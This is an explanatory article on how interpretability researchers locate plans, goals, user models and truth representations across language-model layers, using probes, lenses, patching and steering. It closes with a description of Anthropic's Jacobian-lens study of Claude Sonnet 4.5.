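# Which layers of language models represent plans, goals, user models and truthfulness

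## What does it mean for a layer to represent a plan, a goal or a belief?

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every word or word piece that could come next, appending one of them, and repeating the process. It computes these probabilities in a series of steps called layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers that no engineer wrote and that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent.

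Some of that research looks for quite abstract content, such as the word a model will use to end a line of verse, the task it is carrying out, the age or opinions of the person it is talking to, or the truth of a sentence. Papers report that a model "represents" such content at a certain layer. The word "represents" covers several different findings, some much stronger than others, and telling them apart requires knowing a little about how these models work.

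### From text to word scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. In a large model, each vector is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn then processes these vectors.

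Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". Attention can add information from "New" to the vector at "Orleans", and information from the whole phrase to the vector at "in", where the model needs it to predict "Louisiana". The second operation is a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

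Neither operation replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. If h(ℓ, i) stands for the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ − 1, i) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no computation itself but lets all layers exchange information. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. They saw hints that some components remove information by adding the negative of what they read. Content added at layer 10 may therefore still be present at layer 20, so finding it at layer 20 doesn't show which layer added it.

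After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix W_U, called the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position of the input, but only the prediction at the last position is used to extend the text.

An internal state is identified by both a layer and a token position, so a claim that gives only the layer is incomplete. Layer 30 at the last word of a line may hold something quite different from layer 30 at the line break that follows. Token positions for the same text can also differ between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyme in three model families and had to account for Qwen3 and Llama-3 combining a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate.

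Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models that have different numbers of layers. The largest models in that study have 62 layers (Gemma-3-27B), 64 (Qwen3-32B) and 80 (Llama-3.1-70B). Relative depth, the layer number as a percentage of the total, puts layer 30 at 48% in the Gemma model and 38% in the Llama model. Researchers can use relative depth to compare positions, but they have to test whether two models do the same work at the same percentage.

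### What would count as having the state

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of something. The pattern must carry information about that thing. The model must use the information, so that its performance on the relevant task drops if a researcher removes it. It must also be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the thing. The evidence needed to meet these conditions differs for plans, goals and beliefs.

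In the narrow sense that current experiments can test, a plan is an internal state that represents a word the model has yet to write. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that this state cause the model both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). One of the paper's test sentences is "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". A model plans backward here if it writes "an" because a state for "accountant" is already active. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may also represent "Austin" early, but it could write "is" without representing the capital at all.

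Hanna and Ameisen require more than the ability to predict a future word from the model's vectors, because a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test without planning anything. A planning site is therefore a layer and token position that holds a future word and where changing that word changes the text the model writes.

A task is the operation that a prompt calls for, such as translating or counting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests contrasting "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which isolates something close to a task because only the requested attribute changes. A model has a task state if some vector differs between such prompts, stays similar across other landmarks and wordings, and switches the answer from Rome to Italy when a researcher copies it from the second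 prompt's run into the first's. A goal in the fuller sense is an outcome that governs choices over many steps, and the prompt may never mention it. Showing that a model represents a goal takes more evidence, since the same state would have to shift the model's choices in situations that have little in common except the goal.

A user model is what a language model represents about the person it is talking to, including their age, education, opinions and beliefs about the topic. Errors help distinguish a user model from a record of the user's wording. If a retired chemist writes in teenage slang, a state that tracks vocabulary will correctly register the slang, but a state that represents age may wrongly indicate a teenager, and the language model should then pitch its answer to one. Evidence for a user model would therefore be a state that follows the inferred person across different cues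 and that, when altered, changes how the language model explains things or which opinions it endorses. The language model must also represent the user's beliefs separately from the facts, because "the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be true even though "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false.

For truthfulness, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a model has an internal representation of truth if it tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. They name four requirements, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Many experiments look for a truth direction, a direction in a layer's vector space along which true and false statements separate. But the statements may separate because of some other feature that correlates with truth in the training examples. *Representation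 in large language models* (2025) discusses classifiers that apparently learned such a feature. They did well on plain statements but failed on negated ones, even after training on the positive versions of the same statements and on other negations.

Lying, in the working sense of a knowing falsehood, also requires the model to represent its statement as false. An honest mistake can produce exactly the same text, so the difference must be in the model's internal state.

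### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. The language model itself stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the model as a function f from a text to an output, its state at layer ℓ as f_ℓ, and the probe as a second function g from that state to some property, such as a part of speech. For a yes/no property the usual linear probe is

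P(yes) = σ(w · h(ℓ, i) + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until P is near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far the vector lies along it. To detect hazards, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) fits a probe of this form at every layer, a procedure called a layer sweep. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might infer features that the network does not use.

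The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding, which normally runs only after the last layer, to an intermediate vector:

scores = W_U h(ℓ, i)

The result is a ranking of the vocabulary, roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The top-ranked word at layer 10 may fall in the ranking at later layers, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a word. Rankings from early layers are especially hard to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a version with a trained correction does. A more recent correction, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ranks the words that a state makes the model more likely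 to produce now or later.

Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead of reading it. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its vectors. The researcher then runs a similar target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which vectors carry that information.

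The source prompt determines what the map can show. An Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would show which layers represent the prompt's language, but not which represent the landmark. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for that behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can disagree. When either of two components is enough, disabling one changes nothing, and when both are needed, restoring only one changes nothing. Real models do contain backup components, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

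Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtain the direction from a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They record the vectors for both at the same layer, subtract one from the other, multiply the difference by a strength c and add it while the model reads a new prompt:

h(ℓ, i) becomes h(ℓ, i) + c · (h_love − h_hate)

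With this addition, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult continued it with a declaration of love instead. A similar vector for weddings in the older model GPT-2-XL worked from the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of outputs were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. The best layer for adding a vector is one from which the rest of the network can use it, but the model may form the concept at a different layer when it processes text about weddings without the vector.

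### The end of a rhyming line

Ma and Rui ask models to complete couplets. One first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The line break is a useful place to look for a plan because the model has not yet written any of the second line. The next word is "and", and "night" is the eighth. The vector at the line break might already encode "night", or only the sound "-ight", or nothing about the rhyme.

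To train a probe, a researcher collects many first lines, lets the model complete each one, and stores the vector at the line break together with the rhyme word the model wrote. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. Because the answer can be any word, the probe uses a softmax over the whole vocabulary instead of σ. Suppose a probe at some middle layer predicts "night" for a line that ends in "fright" and was not in its training set. The rhyme is then decodable at the line break, but the model may not have chosen it yet. Attention may only have carried information about the sound of "fright" forward to the line break. Since few common words rhyme with "fright", a trained probe could infer "night" from that information alone, and its score would be the same whether or not the model had chosen the word.

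The logit lens avoids the second difficulty because it is not trained and so cannot learn rhymes. If "night" ranked near the top in the middle layers and "and" replaced it in the last layers, that would suggest the model had stored "night" for later use. The absence of "night" would mean little, because the lens uses the matrix that predicts the next token, which is "and". Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students try the lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student tested a "roses are red" template, but the first prompt produced a more common word that did not rhyme. On the second attempt, near-rhyming fragments such as "uu" and "aroo" appeared in intermediate layers before the model settled on a rhyme. Even a clear result like this does not show whether any later layer uses the fragments.

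For patching, the source line can be "She felt a sudden sense of fear,", which keeps the grammar and most of the meaning but changes the rhyme. The researcher copies its vector at the line break into the "fright" run, at one layer, and lets the model continue. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, Ma and Rui drew 20 completions for each pair of prompts and counted how many rhymed with the source. An ending such as "and hoped that someone would appear" would show that the vector can redirect the rhyme, but not whether it represents the word "appear" or only its sound. To establish backward planning, a researcher must also show that the words in between changed to suit the new ending.

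A patch that fails to change the rhyme is harder to interpret. The original word "fright" is still one or two tokens back with its vectors unchanged, and every later position can attend to it directly. The rhyme might therefore survive even if the model normally uses information from the line break as well.

A steering experiment would average the line-break vectors over many lines that end in one rhyme sound, subtract the average for another sound, and add the difference to a fresh prompt. Ma and Rui used 100 lines per sound and a strength of 1.5. If the second line now takes the new rhyme, the later layers respond to that direction at that place. But the model may never put such a vector there on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly mild assumptions that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the state that steering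 produces. Almost any change to a vector of thousands of numbers would make an exact match surprising, so the proof alone does not make steering uninformative. A better reason for caution is that the paper's searches in three models also found no prompt that came close.

### Decodable and causally used

Information is decodable at a layer and position if a probe can read it there. It is causally used there if altering it changes what the model does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a small network that adds three digits i, j and k. The hidden layer has three units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second unit and ignores the others. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j for every input, but changing that unit from 5 to 50 leaves the output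 at 9, so i + j is decodable there but not causally used.

The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the probe and the network don't interact after the probe receives its vectors. Large models can show the same gap. Ma and Rui found it for the rhyme at the line break in most of the models they tested.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, trace the confusion to the word "representation", which scientists apply at three levels: to any state that carries information, to a state that holds useful information in a format other parts of the system could use, and to a state that those parts do use. A linear probe tests for the second. If the probe fails, the information may still be present. The retina, for example, carries enough information to identify an object, but a linear readout could not do so until the brain has processed the signal further.

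Causal evidence can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patched vector may conflict with the surrounding activations and push the model into a state it would never otherwise enter, and that one patch can change several correlated variables at once. It calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation (deleting the state) destroys it, and that the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Even then, the finding applies only to the kinds of prompts the researcher contrasted. For example, if a vector switches "fright" to "fear" at the end of a couplet, this shows that it plays a role in rhyming, but its role in prose needs a separate test.

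## Why can the best layer for a probe mislead?

A layer sweep gives a curve of probe scores against depth. Each score measures how well a simple function of the vector at one layer and one token position predicts the label, and it depends on the input text and the probe as well as the model. Papers often report only the layer with the highest score, the "best layer", but this is not necessarily where the model holds the property.

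### What the text already gives away

Suppose a probe predicts a book's publication year from a model's vector at the last token of the title. Its score is R², the share of the variation in years that its predictions explain. Always guessing the average year scores 0, and getting every year right scores 1. At layer 20 the probe scores 0.60. A word like "Ye" or "Cyber" in a title is a strong clue to the year, and a classifier that counts letter sequences could pick this up without any language model. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents when books came out.

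Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a restricted description of the input, such as its spelling. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If T is the target, O the restricted description and I the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

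Here Var(T | O) is the spread in years that remains among books whose titles share the same description. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the model computes its vectors from the input. (The ceiling assumes an ideal predictor, which already knows whatever the model learned in training.) The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

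U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, the floor for these titles is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.90. The probe at layer 20 scores 0.60, so it recovers (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25 of the headroom. On a second set of books, with a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.70, the same score would recover 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. If layer 5 scores 0.52 on the first set, it is nearly level with layer 20 on the raw plot but has recovered only 5% of the headroom.

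Normalising this way can't move the peak, since the floor and ceiling are the same for every layer. The peak may still be in the wrong place if later layers discard the spelling while working out the date, because a probe on those layers loses the easy clues. Garg therefore also defines a version of U where the probe receives the restricted description along with the model's vector, so the score measures only what the layer adds. An earlier study that Garg cites gave probes a model's word embeddings alongside each layer and found that deeper layers added more than separate scores had suggested.

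The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies, a task that requires inferring how much the true effect varies between studies. On noisier data, the probe's R² for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model still extracted about the same share of the available information, although the drop in R² alone would suggest that its representation had got worse.

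The method gives mixed results on published probes. Othello-GPT is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A floor based only on who placed each disc, ignoring flips, predicts the state of a square with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe for black, white or empty scores only 74%. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom. Spelling alone predicts the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, and published probes on two Llama-2 models reach 0.88 and 0.91. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so they offer no evidence of a city map. Wording also accounts for most of the published scores for user traits, but not for the scores of truth probes that transfer between certain datasets.

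U is only as reliable as its floor and ceiling. With a weaker floor that uses only the move number and the square, the linear black/white/empty probe would recover 33% of the headroom. For the language models, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which lowers a positive U. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower U further. Comparing a probe with its floor is more reliable than the exact value of U. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at any probe scores.

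### What the probe learns for itself

A flexible enough probe can learn a task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this effect with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "run" might be tag 17 wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

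They ran the test on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account. On the first of these, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that a probe can often use a word's identity to predict its part of speech.

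Ranking layers by selectivity can also mislead, because selectivity falls wherever word identity is easy to read, even if the layer represents part of speech perfectly well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation may already contain the information the random task needs, so success on that task is not always due to the probe itself.

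More recent work designs the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On average, the real probes led by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, and their lead in Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.263.

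### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information the model doesn't use, as with the rhyme information at the line break in most of the models Ma and Rui tested. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still predicted tense from the models' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the models started with. In one architecture, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% when those vectors were initialized randomly.

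In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and continued until no classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common class. A probe on BERT's final vectors was 85% accurate at telling whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Deleting broad part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

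Elazar and colleagues then repeated the deletion at each layer. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, deleting part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. But probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so picking the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed layer 3. When the word was visible, probes were over 80% accurate at every layer, but the deletion hurt most at layer 11.

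Deletion results can also be hard to interpret. Deletion misses information that a linear classifier can't find, and it removes anything correlated with what the classifier does find. Later layers can then rebuild the deleted information. When the words were visible, deleting part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points. Deletion at an early layer may therefore have a small effect even if the model uses the information there.

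Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer a model into performing a task even though the logit lens cannot decode them.

### The same property with a different curve

To get a model's vector for a word such as "grief", a researcher has to choose what text to put the word in. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) show how much this choice matters. They probed 10 models for 58 features of words, such as how concrete, familiar or emotionally positive people judge a word to be. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging over 50 sentences from web text.

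The curves for words on their own had pronounced peaks late in the network, while those for the same words in context were much flatter, staying at 80–90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. Context also raised selectivity for every feature. The method affected the results about as much as the model did, so a study that uses only one method cannot show whether its peak comes from the model or from the method.

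The best layer also depends on the score used. Five of the models are encoders, which read text in both directions, as BERT does. In these models, the best layer fell in the last fifth of the layers 7% of the time when chosen by selectivity, but 30% of the time when chosen by raw R². The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model.

When probe scores are nearly flat across layers, a little noise can shift the maximum by many layers. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) therefore distinguishes the layer with the highest score from the saturation layer, the first to reach 95% of that score. Tikhomirova and Wulff use a centre of mass, the average relative depth with each layer weighted by how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. By this measure, the models broadly agreed on the order of features. With vectors averaged over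 contexts, the rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and it reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. The order of features may therefore be more reliable than the depth of any one feature. A centre of mass can still mislead, because a curve with equal peaks at 20% and 80% depth has its centre at 50%, where a probe may find nothing.

### A process spread over many layers

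Curves with more than one peak are common. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, through 35 models and found an average of 2.20 separate regions per concept in each model. The method compares texts that express a concept (group A) with texts that do not (group B) and computes three quantities at each layer ℓ.

Separation is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, divided by the typical spread within a group:

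S(ℓ) = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The trace tr Σ adds up a group's variance over all dimensions. Coherence is the share of the total variance, with both groups pooled, that lies along the single largest direction:

C(ℓ) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after averaging over a window of three layers to reduce noise:

v(ℓ) = S̃(ℓ) − S̃(ℓ − 1)

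Suppose the separation between groups is 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 over five layers. The best layer for a probe would be the fourth or fifth, but velocity is highest at the third, where the groups are moving apart fastest. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers between the low points on either side of a peak in separation. In Pythia-1.4B, the concept of temporal order has two zones, with peaks at 17% and 50% depth. A search for the best layer would return only the deeper peak. The directions that separate the groups at shallow and deep peaks have an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), so a probe trained at one peak may track something different from a probe trained at the other.

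The zones describe the shape of a curve and give little information about where a model does its computation. They cover the whole network by construction, so every layer belongs to one, and in GPT-2-XL a single zone for causation spans all 48 layers. High coherence can come from variation unrelated to the concept. Henry also reports that causal effects do not line up with the separation peak. The order of concepts by depth also depends on how depth is measured. When Henry took each concept's depth from the zone with the highest overall score, the order was almost unrelated across models (a median rank correlation of 0.05). Taking it from the tallest peak raised the correlation to 0.43. Partly for this reason, the second version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim of strong agreement.

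### What patching can and cannot locate

Patching can show that a model uses a vector, but it is less good at showing where the model produced the information. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words. If a researcher copies the neuron's output into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" again. This test doesn't reveal the head, although the circuit depends on it, because the neuron's output already includes the information the head copied. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching in real models likewise finds where information takes effect or comes together, but tracing it to its source requires experiments on the weights.

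Patching at either end of the model can also mislead, because the result is certain in advance. The next-token scores depend only on the last layer's vector at the final position, so replacing that vector produces the source run's answer in any model, however it is organised inside. If two prompts differ in a single token, replacing that token's vector before the first layer amounts to changing the prompt. Only the layers in between are informative. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows the pattern in an 18-layer model that makes predictions from tables, here on data where the answer depends on a product of two columns. Patching the altered column has the most effect in layers 0 to 4. Patching the position that holds the answer does almost nothing in early layers and restores about 100% of the original prediction at layer 17. Layer 17 has the highest score for that position,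 but the model could have done the multiplication much earlier.

A patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" may therefore have overwritten the answer without changing any representation of the landmark. To check, researchers can patch the same vector into a prompt with a different question, such as which language people speak near the Colosseum. The model should answer "French" if the vector represents the Louvre, but will more likely answer "Paris" if the vector contains only the answer to the first question.

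Unusual profiles should be checked before they are interpreted. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching StableLM-2 1.6B gave full recovery or more at every layer, including the earliest, which the paper treats as the sign of a faulty patch. Recovery above 100% does not by itself prove a fault, since a patch can overshoot and the TabPFN experiments also produced such values. But a curve that is equally high at every layer cannot show which layers matter. The same paper found no effect from any single layer in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Many layers may contribute to the effect together, or the patch may have missed the layer that matters. Patching several consecutive layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.

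Testing too few layers can produce a false negative. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped internal vectors between a base model and its fine-tuned version to see which ones account for the difference in behaviour. In Apertus, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's vectors for the text closed 22–46% of the gap at layers 2 to 12 and had no effect from layer 14 onward. Someone who tested only the upper half of the layers would have concluded that the vectors for the text play no part.

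### What a claim about a layer needs

"The model represents a book's date at layer 20" could mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The date is decodable at layer 20 | A probe score clearly above a floor chosen in advance and above a control task, at a stated token position |
| The date is most decodable at layer 20 | The whole curve with its uncertainty, and a similar peak when the researcher extracts the vectors differently or uses another score |
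| The model uses the date at layer 20 | A change to the vector there that alters answers depending on the date without stating it, such as whether the author could have owned a telephone, and does so more than a random change of the same size |
| Layer 20 works out the date | A patch limited to what layer 20 itself adds, with an effect that patching the same position at layer 19 does not have |

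## Do layers follow a general order from input to abstract content to output?

The first layer of a language model processes the input tokens, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. Experiments can test whether the layers in between divide the work in a regular order. If there is such an order, researchers would know roughly where to start looking for a plan or a belief.

Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes at every layer of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes could do simple tasks using vectors from shallow layers but needed deeper layers for harder tasks. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages: the model joins word pieces into larger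 units, builds up features of the text, gathers support for candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction. Because swapping neighbouring layers does so little harm, this order can only describe stretches of layers. Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that vectors from middle layers often work better than those from the last layer for tasks such as classifying and clustering texts.

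These studies did not show which concepts the middle layers hold while a model works out a particular answer, or whether the answer depends on them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examined both questions, mainly in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its main tool was the Jacobian lens (J-lens).

### How the Jacobian lens works

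By applying the unembedding W_U directly, the logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last. The J-lens instead measures how a small change at an intermediate layer carries through to the end of the network. If the vector at position i changes slightly, the final vectors at i and at every later position j change too. The Jacobian ∂h(final, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i) is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The J-lens matrix for layer ℓ is the average of these tables:

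J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i)], over all positions i, all positions j ≥ i, and many prompts

Anthropic's researchers averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. (For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

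lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each token has its own direction at each layer, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. This vector is the token's row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ).

The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a small push towards "spider" should make "8" more likely. In a hypothetical story about an attic, the same push might favour "web", and in a list of animals it might favour "spider" itself. Averaging over many unrelated prompts largely cancels these context-specific effects and leaves the direction's general tendency to make the model produce the word "spider" at some point.

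The tuned lens, an earlier correction to the logit lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers train each matrix to match the model's final prediction. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses the difference in a review for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A trained map learns what usually follows from a state, including the results of later computation. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off that computation, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

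One of Anthropic's test prompts has the answer "red" and requires the model to identify Mars as an intermediate step. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only uninterpretable fragments before 58% depth, and the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onward. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the other two lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Nanda points out that most of its measured lead over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later positions. Versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

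The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens. If an intermediate concept the model doesn't write out is "photosynthesis", the lens can show at most "phot". Its output is also unordered, so a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three.

### A small part of the state with a large effect

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any state. Anthropic's researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be reproduced by adding a few J-lens vectors, typically at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space component of any other state is the nearest such sum. After subtracting what random directions would explain, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

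The J-space component affects answers much more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers took 90 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate, such as a country that the text only hints at, and built a probe direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens. They split each direction into a J-space component, which held roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component for that of another concept changed the answer accordingly in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space component at its original values, which prevented later layers from rebuilding the concept there. Most of what the probe direction picks up is therefore decodable but has little effect on the answer unless it passes through the J-space component.

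### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To see where the J-space is active, the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so that a layer's number is its relative depth. They then compared the layers' sets of J-lens vectors. For each layer, they tabulated how similar every token's vector is to every other token's. They compared these tables between layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

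CKA(K, M) = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖M‖)

K and M are the tables of two layers after centring, and ⟨K, M⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is 1 when the tables agree up to scale, even if the vectors point in different directions. The layers fell into three blocks, which the researchers call the sensory region (roughly the first third of the network), the workspace (a long middle block) and the motor region (a short block at the end). They put the workspace at about 38% to 92% of the depth.

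Four other measures change at about the same layers. The first is how often the top J-lens words include the model's actual next token. The second is the excess kurtosis of the J-lens scores, E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few scores are far above the rest. The third is persistence, which is how often the same word stays on top across nearby token positions, compared with shuffled positions. The fourth is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to describe most of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

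| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence across positions | Near the shuffled level | Highest | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
| Dimensions covered | Few | Most | Rises again, by less |

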